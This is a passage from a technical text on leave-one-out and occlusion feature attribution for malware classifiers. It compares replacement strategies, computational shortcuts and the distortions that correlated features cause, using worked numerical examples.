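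Transformers offer another option because each position collects information from the others through a mechanism called attention. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) block attention to the removed token. They multiply the attention weights by a mask of ones and zeros, then rescale them to add up to 1, as the paper's supplement describes. Unlike deletion, this leaves the remaining tokens in their original positions.

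Traces of the removed word may remain whatever replaces it. Covert and colleagues require that the output after removal not depend on the removed feature's value. Blurring part of an image fails this test because large shapes are still visible. Removing one byte-pair fragment of a function name fails in a similar way if the model can recognise the name from the other fragments, so the analyst should remove them all together.

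### Reports no program would produce

Removing a word can leave an input that is valid but unusual. A Windows program that fetches a web page with InternetOpenUrlW normally has to call InternetOpenW first to start an internet session. If an analyst removes "InternetOpenW" and leaves "InternetOpenUrlW", the remaining text describes a program that used a session it never opened.

Logistic regression adds up the weights, so the odd combination has no special effect on the logit. A neural network can respond to combinations, and its training data probably contained few or no examples like this one. The drop then measures both the loss of the evidence and the network's reaction to a strange report.

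Kim and colleagues expect such reactions to exaggerate the importance of minor words, because neural networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. In a malware report, this could produce a small positive drop for almost every token. To control for this kind of problem, *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, measures the effect of zeroing the highest-ranked word and subtracts the average effect of zeroing 20 randomly chosen words. An analyst who has already removed every token in turn could subtract the document's median drop without running the classifier again. This would correct for a general loss of confidence, but not for a reaction to breaking up one particular pair of calls.

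Hase and colleagues argue that when replacing a word changes a given trained model's prediction, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. They therefore consider a common objection to unfamiliar inputs too weak. The objection is that nobody can tell whether a fall in performance comes from the missing information or from the unfamiliarity of the input.

Hase and colleagues object that people assume an importance score reflects what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike anything in the training data, the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and on settings the designer chose for other reasons. They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. If an analyst replaces the word with the mask token, every explanation relies on the model's prediction for a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in the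 training data.

A developer could test for this in a malware classifier by training several copies on the same reports with different random seeds. If the copies agree on real reports but show very different drops when "InternetOpenW" is removed, the drop is a poor guide to what the model learned from the data.

To find the least disruptive replacements, Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from two text datasets. They tested BERT and the related model RoBERTa with ten random seeds each, and took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the input was more familiar to the model. Blocking attention and using the mask token reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, the zero embedding was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. With RoBERTa on the same reviews, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention.

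They prefer to change the training. For each document in a batch, they add a copy with the same label and at least half of its words removed, so the model also learns from text with gaps. This improved accuracy on the altered texts by up to 22.9 points and removed most of the differences between replacements, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points.

Retraining an existing malware detector produces a different model. Basu and Chakraborty make this point about a similar method and argue that an audit should test the model in use. Retraining also causes a problem with word-presence vectors, where a 0 already means that the program did not do something. Covert and colleagues note that a model trained with missing features learns to treat zeros as missing values. A malware classifier trained this way could no longer distinguish a behaviour that did not happen from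 one that was hidden, even though the absence of a behaviour can be useful evidence. A sequence model avoids this problem if it has a separate token for gaps.

### Filling the gap with plausible words

Kim and colleagues take a different approach and ask how the model would respond if another plausible word stood in the same place. They hide token $i$, have BERT estimate how likely each candidate word $w$ is to fill the gap, and average the scores:

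$$f(x_{-i}) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w) .$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the document without the token, and $f(x_{-i}, w)$ is its score with $w$ in the gap. The attribution is the difference in log odds between the original score and this average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so the method skips candidates with a likelihood of $10^{-5}$ or less.

Kim and colleagues give the example of the last comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun", a sentence that a classifier rates as positive with a score of 0.979. Replacing the comma with "not" would lower the score to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002. The average score across BERT's suggestions, weighted by likelihood, is 0.978, so the method attributes almost none of the positive rating to the comma. In a test that replaces the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions, they reported better results with this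 method than with padding or the unknown token.

Pham, Bui and colleagues point out in *Double Trouble* (2021) that this test favours a method that also uses BERT. Using six metrics and three datasets, they compared the method with plain leave-one-out, which deletes the word. They set aside two metrics because each favours whichever method removes words the same way the metric does. On the other four, they found no evidence that plausible replacements were better than deletion.

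Replacing words with BERT's predictions did clearly worse than plain deletion in some tests. On reading passages averaging about 299 tokens, plain deletion agreed better with the parts people had marked as important (F1 score of 0.23, against 0.09 for the BERT method). Pham and colleagues also replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights, which should change the attributions a great deal. On film reviews, the attributions of 71% of words changed sign under plain deletion, compared with 62% under the BERT method.

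One of the two reasons they give for the result is that a single missing word does little harm. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, while removing about half of the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26. Hase and colleagues always removed at least 20% of the words, so their comparison of replacements probably overstates how much the choice matters for leave-one-out.

The method itself also has a flaw. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT predicts the hidden word "hot" with a likelihood of 0.9997. The average therefore consists almost entirely of the original sentence's score, and "hot" gets an attribution close to zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily. This is common, since BERT's first guess was the original word 49% to 65% of the time. A language model trained on sandbox reports would probably guess the original word even more often, because so much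 of their text is repetitive. For example, "CurrentVersion" is an easy guess after "Software\Microsoft\Windows".

With a word-presence vector, the size of this effect is easy to calculate because the gap has only two possible values. Let $q$ be the probability of putting the token back. The averaged score is $q f(x) + (1-q) f(x_{j\to 0})$, and subtracting it from the original score gives

$$f(x) - \big[q f(x) + (1-q) f(x_{j\to 0})\big] = (1-q)\, d_j(x) .$$

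The result is the ordinary single-document drop multiplied by $1-q$. Several of the removal methods that Covert and colleagues catalogue differ only in how they choose $q$. Take a token with a single-document drop of 0.30 that occurs in 40% of all reports, and suppose that the rest of this report makes its presence 95% certain:

| How the method fills the gap | $q$ | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0.300 |
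| Both values equally likely | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| As often as the token occurs in the collection | 0.40 | 0.180 |
| As likely as the other tokens make it | 0.95 | 0.015 |

Covert and colleagues argue that only the last of these is consistent with the standard rules of probability. It works well for measuring how much a token adds to what the other tokens already reveal. But an analyst who wants to know whether the classifier relies on "InternetOpenW" would be misled by a result that is 20 times smaller only because "InternetOpenUrlW" is also in the report.

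Plausible replacements are more useful when many words disappear at once. Pham and colleagues found that filling LIME's gaps with BERT improved its results when they retrained classifiers without the top-ranked words, but did not improve agreement with human annotators. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps and kept every other word unchanged. On 150 short texts, its word rankings matched human judgements 34% to 135% better than LIME's, depending on the dataset. The explanations therefore look sensible to people, but they may still be wrong about the model. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between agreement with human annotators and their own measure of faithfulness.

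### Correcting the scores afterwards

Sridhar and colleagues keep the placeholder and correct the model's output. A placeholder can push predictions towards one class, and they measure this bias by comparing how often the model chooses each class before and after random removals. They then fit a linear adjustment to the logits so that the prediction for an altered input matches the one for the original. This requires no access to the model's internals. They tested the method on images, on medical tables and on a Llama language model whose input words they replaced with the string "UNKWORDS".

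The correction seems less suitable for leave-one-out on malware. With a single logit $z$, it has the form $az + c$. If $a$ is positive, it cannot change the order of the tokens within a document, because it applies the same formula to every altered copy. It may also remove part of a real effect. A report missing most of its suspicious calls should look more benign, but the correction would treat that shift as an error. The bias also grows with the share of the input removed, and the language tests removed at least 10%, far more than one word in a long report.

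### Which replacement suits which classifier

For a word-presence vector, zero is the best choice, whether the model is a logistic regression, a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees. For TF-IDF, it makes sense to delete the word from the text and rerun the whole pipeline, because that reproduces what the system would do with the edited text. An analyst who wants to read the model's weights can instead edit the vector without rescaling it, but should report that.

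For a sequence model, the best replacement is usually one that appeared often in its training data. If the developer replaced rare words with an unknown token, that token is a reasonable first choice. If the developer dropped rare words, deletion is more natural because the training reports already had such gaps. For classifiers built on BERT, Hase and colleagues recommend the mask token or blocked attention. Blocking attention would not be enough in a model like Neurlux, which has other layers that pass information between neighbouring words.

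For a prompted language model such as Gemini, deletion is the practical option. In a JSON report, deleting a value can leave an empty field that itself looks suspicious. Deleting the label as well avoids this, but the drop in score then reflects the removal of the whole field rather than the value alone.

When no replacement is clearly right, Basu and Chakraborty recommend trying at least two. In their most extreme case, the top-ranked words in an explanation of a Llama model beat random selections 86.4% of the time with the other words deleted, but only 42.6% of the time with the other words replaced by words from other texts. A malware analyst could rank tokens once by replacing each with the unknown token and once by deleting each, and be cautious about any token that ranks high on only one list. Making the second list doubles the number of altered reports the classifier has to score.

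## How many predictions the method needs

Each single-document drop takes one new prediction, and all the drops in a document share the prediction for the unaltered text. An analyst who sets every vocabulary entry to zero in turn therefore needs $N(V+1)$ predictions for $N$ documents and $V$ tokens. Skipping the absent tokens, as the procedure set out earlier does, reduces the total to

$$N + \sum_j n_j ,$$

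where $n_j$ is again the number of documents that contain token $j$.

The example below has 10,000 reports, a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 1,500 distinct vocabulary words per report. Its times assume a classifier that makes 10,000 predictions a second. Gradient methods run the model forwards and then backwards to get the slopes for all the words at once. The table counts each such pass as three predictions because the backward part takes roughly twice as much work as the forward part.

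| Method | Runs of the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every vocabulary word | 500 million | 14 hours |
| Remove only the words present | 15 million | 25 minutes |
| Gradient | 10,000, forwards and backwards | 3 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 64 steps | 640,000, forwards and backwards | 3 minutes |

The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* for Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, gives the same counts in general form. Ablation needs one run per feature for each document, a gradient needs one run per document, and integrated gradients needs one run per step for each document. According to Captum's *Feature Ablation* page, the library's ablation tool treats every number in the input as a separate feature by default. On a word-presence vector, that default produces the 500 million runs in the first row, so a loop that skips the zeros is worth writing.

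With a slower model, the difference matters much more. At 100 predictions a second, 15 million predictions take almost two days and 500 million take about two months. Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller (2021) published more than 200,000 explanations of Transformer text classifiers in *Thermostat* so that other researchers would not have to recompute them. Computing them took over 10,000 hours of GPU time, or about three minutes per explanation. That average covers five methods, from a single gradient to occlusion and sampled Shapley values, so it doesn't show how long occlusion alone takes.

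### Shortcuts that give the exact answer

Logistic regression needs no reruns at all. Removing token $j$ lowers the logit by $w_j$, so the drop in the score is

$$d_j = \sigma(z) - \sigma(z - w_j) .$$

The analyst computes one logit per report, 10,000 in the illustration, and gets all 15 million drops by simple arithmetic.

In a feedforward network, which passes the word-presence vector through several layers in turn, only the first layer has a similar shortcut. Before applying its nonlinear function, this layer computes

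$$h = c + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} W_j ,$$

where $c$ is a list of constants and $W_j$ is the column of weights that belongs to token $j$. Removing the token subtracts its column, which gives $h - W_j$. The later layers still have to run again.

If the network has 500 units in its first layer, 100 in its second and a single output, a full prediction takes about 25 million multiplications. Nearly all of them are in the first layer, where each unit has a weight for each of the 50,000 words. With the shortcut, the first layer takes 500 subtractions and the rest of the network about 50,100 multiplications, so the work falls by a factor of nearly 500. Software that already skips zeros would need about 800,000 operations without the shortcut, roughly 16 times as many as with it.

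The update also works for TF-IDF weights, even when the analyst rescales the vector after removing a word. Because the original vector $\phi$ has length 1, the first layer becomes

$$h_{j\to 0} = c + \frac{W\phi - \phi_j W_j}{\sqrt{1-\phi_j^2}} .$$

In the earlier example with "temp" and "run", the weighted sum was 4.6. Subtracting 0.6 for "temp", dividing by 0.8 and adding the constant −3 gives 2.0, the same logit as before.

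With an ensemble of decision trees, the analyst can skip predictions in a different way. A report follows one path through each tree, so removing a word that isn't tested on any of those paths doesn't change the score. The analyst can record a drop of zero for that word without running a prediction. An ensemble of 100 trees, each six levels deep, tests at most 600 words per report, and some of those will be absent from the report and need no prediction either.

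### Why long reports are hard on Transformers

A Transformer has no such simple update, because its layers repeatedly mix information from different positions. Longer reports also take more computation, because there are more words to remove and each rerun processes more text.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, worked out the cost of leave-one-out for passages in a language model's prompt. They use the approximation that a model with $P$ parameters needs $2PT$ operations to read $T$ tokens. If the pieces removed are single tokens and the text has $n$ of them, the model reads $n-1$ tokens $n$ times, at a total cost of

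$$2Pn(n-1) .$$

A report ten times as long therefore takes about 100 times as much computation. The approximation leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the square of the length, so the increase is even larger for very long reports.

The number of predictions grows more slowly with report length if the analyst removes all occurrences of a word at once, because sandbox reports repeat many of the same words. A model like Nebula also limits the computation by reading only 512 tokens. A prompted language model that reads whole reports has no such low limit, so explaining one verdict on a report with 20,000 tokens and 1,500 different words means having the model read about 30 million tokens.

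Some of this work is redundant. In an autoregressive model, the calculations for each position depend only on the text up to that point, so removing a later passage doesn't affect them. Liu and colleagues store and reuse these results. This should halve the work when averaged over all the passages, and they measured a speedup of about 1.6 times. The scores stay the same apart from small rounding errors. A classifier built on BERT can't use this method because each position also draws on the text that follows it. The saving is small when the analyst removes every occurrence of a word that appears throughout a report, because the stored results are valid only up to the first occurrence.

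### Batching and sampling

Batching sends many altered copies through the model together. Captum's ablation tool has a setting for the number of removals to process in one call. The number of predictions stays the same, but a graphics card can work on many of them in parallel. The scores don't change beyond rounding error, and the main limit is memory. A thousand copies of a 50,000-entry vector take up about 200 megabytes at four bytes per entry. With the first-layer shortcut, the analyst can store the 500 first-layer values of each copy instead, which takes 2 megabytes.

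Sampling a random 1,000 of the 10,000 reports would reduce the number of predictions to 1.5 million, which would take two and a half minutes. This sample is usually large enough for common words. A word that occurs in 5,000 reports would still have about 500 drops, and if these have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard error of only 0.0045. A word that occurs in 20 reports would have about two drops and a 12% chance of having none. Such rare words may be the ones that identify a small malware family.

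Sampling separately for each word seems better, for example by using at most 100 of the reports that contain it. The words in the illustration occur in 300 reports on average, so this limit reduces the 15 million predictions to at most 5 million while still including every report for the rare words. For common words, the sample can miss unusual cases. If a word is decisive in 1% of the reports that contain it, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of those cases.

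### Screening words before removing them

An analyst who only needs the highest-ranked words can choose candidates with a faster method, such as a gradient, and then measure their drops exactly. The gradient ranks all the words in a report in one pass. Removing each of the top 100 words separately in every report then takes 1 million predictions instead of 15 million.

Gradients can be misleading here because they describe the effect of a small change in an input. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) uses them to estimate the effect of covering part of a video because the covered region is usually small. But changing a word's entry from 1 to 0 is the largest change possible. If a report has a logit of 6 and one word has a weight of 8, the estimate from the slope of the score is a drop of 0.02, while the actual drop is 0.88. Screening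 on the slope of the logit would catch this word in a logistic regression, but a neural network can have similar flat regions in its inner layers.

Tests on language models, whose internal components researchers can also switch or replace one at a time, suggest that gradient estimates can be unreliable. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared these estimates with exact measurements and found a fairly weak match, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. If a few words account for most of the error in a malware classifier, the analyst could correct it by removing each of those words and rerunning the classifier. The hardest ones to find are those that the gradient wrongly scores near zero.

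*AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of such misses. Attention can be so concentrated on one position that its gradient is almost zero, and large positive and negative effects can cancel out. The paper also suggests checking for misses by testing random groups of the components that the gradient ranked low. A malware analyst could likewise remove random groups of the screened-out words. A large drop in the classifier's score would show that the screening had missed something. Testing several groups is better than testing one, because opposite effects within a group can cancel out.

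Choosing different words in each report also distorts the average drop. A word may make the top 100 only in reports where its effect is large. Averaging over just those reports exaggerates its importance, while counting its drop as zero in the other reports usually understates it. To avoid this, the analyst can use one list of candidate words for the whole collection and remove each candidate wherever it occurs. A list of 1,000 words would need about 300,000 predictions if its words were as common as the average word.

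A smaller model can do the screening instead of a gradient. Liu and colleagues used versions of Llama with 1 to 8 billion parameters to predict which passages mattered to a version with 70 billion. The correlation with the large model's scores was 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for the smallest. The ten passages that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually large effects on the large model. Small models from a different family worked somewhat less well. For a malware classifier, a logistic regression trained on the same reports could do the screening, but it would probably miss words that matter only in combination.

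Liaw and colleagues estimate every leave-one-out value without testing each token. They get each token's straight-line effect from the gradient, estimate the curved part by changing many tokens at once in random directions, and measure the least certain tokens exactly. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of model evaluations grows as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon} ,$$

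however long the text is. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do substantially better in general. The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", meaning that the more complicated terms in its response shrink quickly. Their experiment used a small Llama model and a prompt with only 12 passages, for which they acknowledge that testing every passage might be faster. For malware reports with thousands of tokens the method looks promising, but it needs access to the model's internals, and nobody seems to have tested whether malware classifiers are stable in this sense.

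### Removing sections before words

The analyst can also use a report's structure to choose candidates, first removing each section in turn and then removing individual words only from the sections that caused the largest drops. If a report has 30 sections with 50 different words in each, and no word occurs in more than one section, examining the top three sections takes 30 + 150 = 180 removals instead of 1,500.

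Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues built MExGen on this idea in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025). It removes each sentence of a prompt in turn, then splits only the most important sentences into phrases or words. They split the top quarter of the sentences for summaries by the larger models, and only the top sentence for question answering. The rest of the prompt stays in place.

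The tests of MExGen measured how far the output changed when the top-ranked parts of the text, up to 20% of the tokens, were removed. The main competitor was PartitionSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for spans of text and was allowed at least as many queries as any version of MExGen. The leave-one-out version of MExGen still did better in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For one model that summarises news articles, it scored 13.1 against 9.4 for PartitionSHAP. Versions of MExGen that remove several pieces at once scored 13.6 and 13.8, but they need more queries. The tests didn't measure how much time MExGen saves by skipping most sentences, and because they compare complete methods, they don't show how many important words it overlooks by doing so.

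Liu and colleagues measured the time AttriBoT takes on three question-answering datasets, using about 1,000 questions from each. AttriBoT first removes one paragraph at a time to measure its effect. It then keeps the paragraphs with the largest effects, deletes the rest, and tests the remaining sentences individually. For a text with 50 sentences in 10 equal paragraphs, testing every sentence means processing 50 × 49 = 2,450 sentences. Testing the paragraphs and then the sentences in the two with the largest effects means processing 450 + 90 = 540, about 4.5 times fewer.

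Combining this with stored results and a smaller model made AttriBoT more than 300 times faster in some settings. At about that speed, its agreement with passages that people marked as important fell by only 10%. Much of the gain probably comes from the smaller model, since replacing 70 billion parameters with 1 billion cuts the work 70-fold by itself. A malware classifier that is already small would speed up much less. Deleting the other paragraphs also means that AttriBoT measures the drops from a different text. To calculate an average drop, the analyst would have to restore the full report and measure the chosen words again.

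The paragraph step worked well in their tests because the effect of removing a paragraph closely matched the sum of the effects of removing its sentences, with a correlation of 0.97. But the answer to a question often depends on only a few passages, while the evidence in a malware report may be spread more widely. A section can also contain one word that raises the score and another that lowers it by the same amount. Removing the section then leaves the score unchanged, so the analyst never tests either word.

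Repeated words cause the same problem when the analyst removes whole sections as when they remove single occurrences. In a sandbox report, a file's name may appear under processes, file operations and registry changes, so all three sections may look unimportant when removed one at a time. For prompts, Liu and colleagues recommend deleting duplicates first. Removing every occurrence of the name at once also works, unless a different word in the report provides the same evidence.

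## How correlated words distort the scores

Removing a word from a report can leave the classifier's score unchanged if another word in the report carries the same evidence, even though the classifier relies on both. If the classifier needs two words together, removing either one eliminates their combined effect, so each word is credited with all of it. Training can also distort the scores, because it can split weight in many different ways between words that always occur together without changing any prediction on the training data.

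### When either word is enough

Suppose a classifier scores a report at 0.95 if it contains token A, token B or both, and at 0.05 if it contains neither. In a report that contains both, removing either token alone leaves the score at 0.95, so the drop for each token is 0. Removing both lowers the score to 0.05, a drop of 0.90.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the error with the expression "1 OR 1". It equals 1, and anyone who knows what OR means can still give that answer if the first value is hidden. The first value therefore looks irrelevant, and so does the second by the same reasoning, so neither value gets credit for the answer. They were criticising methods that vary one feature at a time, including the one Kononenko had published with Robnik-Šikonja two years earlier. *Semantic Cooperative Games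 for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, leave-one-out fails because the clone can always do the missing agent's work.

Averaging over many reports helps only a little. Suppose A occurs in 100 reports, and B occurs in 80 of these and nowhere else. B's drop is always 0. A's drop is 0.90 in the 20 reports without B and 0 in the other 80, so its average is 0.18. The classifier treats the two tokens identically, but A ranks well above B because it sometimes appears without B.

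### When both words are needed

Suppose the classifier scores a report at 0.95 if it contains both tokens A and B, and at 0.05 otherwise. Removing either token lowers the score by 0.90, and so does removing both. The two single drops add up to 1.80, twice the joint effect. If the classifier needed ten tokens together, each would have a drop of 0.90, and one piece of evidence could fill the top ten places in the ranking.

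A logistic regression can produce both patterns with the same weights. Give A and B a weight of 6 each and vary what the rest of the report adds to the logit:

| Logit from the rest of the report | Score with both words | Score with one | Score with neither | Drop for one word | Drop for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.9999 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.952 |
| −9 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.0001 | 0.905 | 0.952 |

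At −3, either word is almost enough by itself, but at −9 it takes both. The same pair can therefore look unimportant in one report and decisive in another, depending on the other evidence.

Measuring the drop in the logit solves the problem here, since removing one word always lowers the logit by 6 and removing both lowers it by 12. This doesn't help when the model combines words before it computes the logit. For example, a decision tree might look for B only when A is missing, and give the same output for A alone, B alone or both. Removing either word from a report that contains both would still leave the logit unchanged.

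### How training divides the weight

If A and B occur in exactly the same training reports, only the sum of their weights affects the model's fit, so the data don't determine how to divide it. The split depends on the penalty that developers usually add during training to keep weights small. For linear regression, Zou and Hastie (2005) proved in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that a penalty on squared weights gives identical features equal weights. With a penalty on absolute weights, every split with the same total is equally good, as long as the two weights don't have opposite signs. The same argument works for logistic regression because its fit also depends only on the sum.

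Suppose the best total is 4 and the rest of the report contributes −2 to the logit:

| Weights of A and B | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights | Drop for A | Drop for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.612 | 0.150 |
| 4 and 0 | 16 | 4 | 0.762 | 0 |

All three models give this report a score of 0.881, and removing both words lowers it by 0.762. The squared penalty selects the equal split, which has the smallest sum of squares. The absolute penalty is 4 in every row, so the split that training produces probably depends on incidental details of the software. Zou and Hastie add that the absolute penalty tends to keep only one feature from a group that is highly correlated but not identical, and that the choice is arbitrary. Adding even a small squared penalty makes the weights of identical features equal.

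An equal split also has a disadvantage, because the strongest evidence in the model can end up far down a ranked list when it is divided among many tokens. In a report with a logit of 2, if ten identical tokens share a total weight of 4, each has a weight of 0.4 and a drop of only 0.049. An unrelated token with a weight of 1 has a drop of 0.150 in the same report, so it would rank above all ten.

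Ensembles of decision trees can also rely mainly on one of two correlated features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tested models on data in which one feature was nearly a copy of another. The models mainly used one of the two, and the explanation method labelled the other inactive in 72% of cases for XGBoost, a popular tree-based system. That label describes the model correctly, as does a zero drop for a word with no weight, but a zero drop doesn't show that the word is unrelated to malware.

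### Why malware reports have so many correlated words

Programs in one malware family share code, so the same file names, registry keys and server addresses tend to occur together in their reports. Any one of them may be enough to recognise the family. If they occur in exactly the same reports, they predict the family equally well in the training data. Reports on the Vidar family, for example, could contain dozens of such tokens.

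Windows programs also call API functions in fixed sequences, such as InternetOpenW, InternetOpenUrlW and InternetReadFile for a download. A neural network could treat these calls as interchangeable signs of a download. It could also learn that a download matters only if the program then runs the downloaded file, so that the score depends on several calls together.

Tokenizers also create correlations by splitting paths. For example, "Software\Microsoft\Windows\CurrentVersion\Run" becomes five tokens. "Run" has many meanings elsewhere in a report, so a model that reads words in order may respond to it only after "CurrentVersion". Removing either token then removes the whole signal, so each gets full credit for it. Data collection can also make words correlate, which is a separate problem.

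### Switching off a malware detector's inputs

Rhode, Burnap and Jones (2017), in *Early-Stage Malware Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, found larger effects on a malware detector when they removed several inputs together. They trained networks to recognise malware from its first seconds of activity in a sandbox. The inputs were ten measurements of the machine, not words. They were recorded once a second and included processor use, memory use, network traffic and the number of running processes.

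They switched an input off by setting it to zero. They had rescaled the data so that zero was the average in the training set, so a switched-off input looked average instead of absent. They then divided the fall in accuracy by the number of inputs switched off, and averaged this "impact factor" over different combinations.

With four seconds of data, switching off a single input sometimes made two of the three networks slightly more accurate, by up to 0.2 percentage points. The test set had about 500 files, so 0.2 points is roughly one file and probably means nothing. The impact factors grew as more inputs were switched off. In one network, they grew for all ten inputs. In the most accurate network, processor use by the operating system had a large impact from the start, and its factor hardly changed.

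In the invented classifier where either word is enough, the loss per word rises from 0 with one word missing to 0.45 with both missing. In the one that needs both words, it falls from 0.90 to 0.45. Rhode and colleagues concluded that the network with rising factors had learned to combine its inputs. More specifically, the rise suggests that the inputs could substitute for one another, as in the first classifier. If the network had needed all of them together, the first removal would probably have caused most of the drop in accuracy. However, accuracy changes only when a verdict flips, so the experiment could have missed many smaller changes in the score.

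They also tried the reverse on about 3,000 samples of ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment, by switching every input off and then switching inputs back on. A network trained without any ransomware and given one second of data identified at most 0.03% of the samples from any single input, but 98.92% from memory use and bytes received together. Testing inputs one at a time would have missed this pair.

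All the files in that test were ransomware, so a network that labeled every file malicious would have scored 100%. The result shows that the verdict depended on a combination of inputs, but not that those two inputs can separate ransomware from ordinary software.

### Shuffling a word between reports

Permutation importance, another common way to rank features, shuffles a feature's values and measures how many more errors the classifier makes. Shuffling a word that occurs in $n_j$ reports changes at most $2n_j$ reports, so shuffling every word once in the earlier illustration takes up to 30 million predictions, twice as many as removal.

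Redundant features can also look unimportant in this test. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on measurements from breast tumours. The forest is 97% accurate on new cases, but shuffling any single feature in the training data lowers its accuracy by at most 0.012, so none of the features appears to matter.

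Correlation can also inflate a feature's apparent importance. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated data with ten features whose effects they chose. Features 1 to 5 had equal effects, and feature 9 had an effect 20% larger. When the features were independent, random forests and neural networks ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, both models ranked them above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly.

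One proposed cause of the distortion is extrapolation, which means making predictions for inputs far from the training data. In a medical model, shuffling pregnancy status across patients would mark men as pregnant as often as women. A random forest has no training examples of pregnant men, so each tree bases its prediction on whichever real examples its splits lead to. Even an irrelevant feature can then appear to affect the prediction. Neural networks gave erratic predictions for such inputs, and copies trained on fresh samples of the same data disagreed widely.

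Removing a word can also create strange reports, such as one with a download but no internet session. Shuffling creates more kinds of strange reports because it also adds the word where it doesn't belong. Which distortion is larger seems to depend on the data. The forest in scikit-learn's example could use many overlapping measurements in place of a shuffled one, whereas each of the two correlated features in the simulation had its own effect.

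*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats the simulation and also finds that ordinary shuffling gives the wrong importance for the correlated pair. It proposes restricting which values can be swapped. Hooker and Mentch tested a similar idea, drawing new values that fit the other features. This avoids the strange inputs but understates the importance of correlated features, which they call the compensation effect. Importance shrinks in the same way when a language model fills a gap with the original word.

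### Removing several words at once

The possible remedies give different results for the two invented classifiers. The last row assumes that A and B always occur together in the training data:

| Measurement | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop for A alone | 0 | 0.90 |
| Drop for A and B together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Joint drop minus the two single drops | 0.90 | −0.90 |
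| Shapley value of A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Drop after retraining without A | 0 | 0 |

Removing a group of correlated words together shows how much the score depends on the group as a whole. Analysts can find the groups by using scikit-learn to cluster words by their correlations and choosing a cut-off by eye. If the 1,500 words in a report form 300 groups, the test takes 300 predictions per report, or five minutes for all 10,000 reports at the speed assumed earlier. Finding the groups may take more computation, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 1.25 billion pairs to compare.

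The group drop doesn't identify which word in the group matters, and it changes with the cut-off. It can also miss redundancy between words in different groups. Two malware families might start at login in different ways, one through the registry and the other through a scheduled task. The words for these methods would rarely occur together, so clustering would put them in separate groups. But in a report that contains both, either could be enough to keep the score high.

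Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, avoid choosing one cut-off by starting with a single feature, adding the feature most correlated with it, measuring the group's importance again, and continuing until the group includes every feature. They retrain the model at each step, but an analyst can plot ordinary ablation drops in the same way without retraining. If either word is enough, the curve starts at 0 for A and jumps to 0.90 when B is added. If the classifier needs both, the curve starts at 0.90 and stays there. In a real report the curve may also fall, since some of the added words will be evidence that the program is benign.

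Removing words in pairs is more precise. The analyst subtracts the two single drops from the joint drop. A positive result means that the words can at least partly replace each other, and a negative one means that they depend on each other. But 1,500 words make 1.12 million pairs, which would take almost two minutes per report and 13 days for the collection. If the words form 300 groups of five, testing only the pairs within each group reduces this to 3,000 pairs per report, or 50 minutes for the whole collection.

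Pairing only the words with the largest single drops saves time but misses redundant words, because their single drops are close to zero. Removing words in pairs also fails when three words carry the same evidence, since removing any two leaves the third.

Hooker and Mentch consider removing or shuffling pairs of features together, then retraining, the most reliable check for the compensation effect. They show that a pair's joint importance can't be calculated from the two separate scores alone. In linear regression, the joint permutation importance of two features with equal weights and spread is $1+\rho$ times the sum of their separate scores, where $\rho$ is their correlation. It equals the sum if the features are uncorrelated and twice the sum if they are identical.

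### Shapley values

With two words, a Shapley value averages over the two orders of adding them to an empty report. If either word alone is enough to raise the score from 0.05 to 0.95, the first word added contributes 0.90 and the second contributes nothing. Each word therefore gets 0.90 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of 0.45. If the classifier needs both words, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.90, so each word again averages 0.45.

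The values add up to 0.90 in both cases, which fixes the missing credit and the double counting. But each word now gets 0.45 in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from these values whether the classifier would still flag the report if one of the words were missing. The drops from removing a single word, 0 in one case and 0.90 in the other, show this directly, so it makes sense to report both measures.

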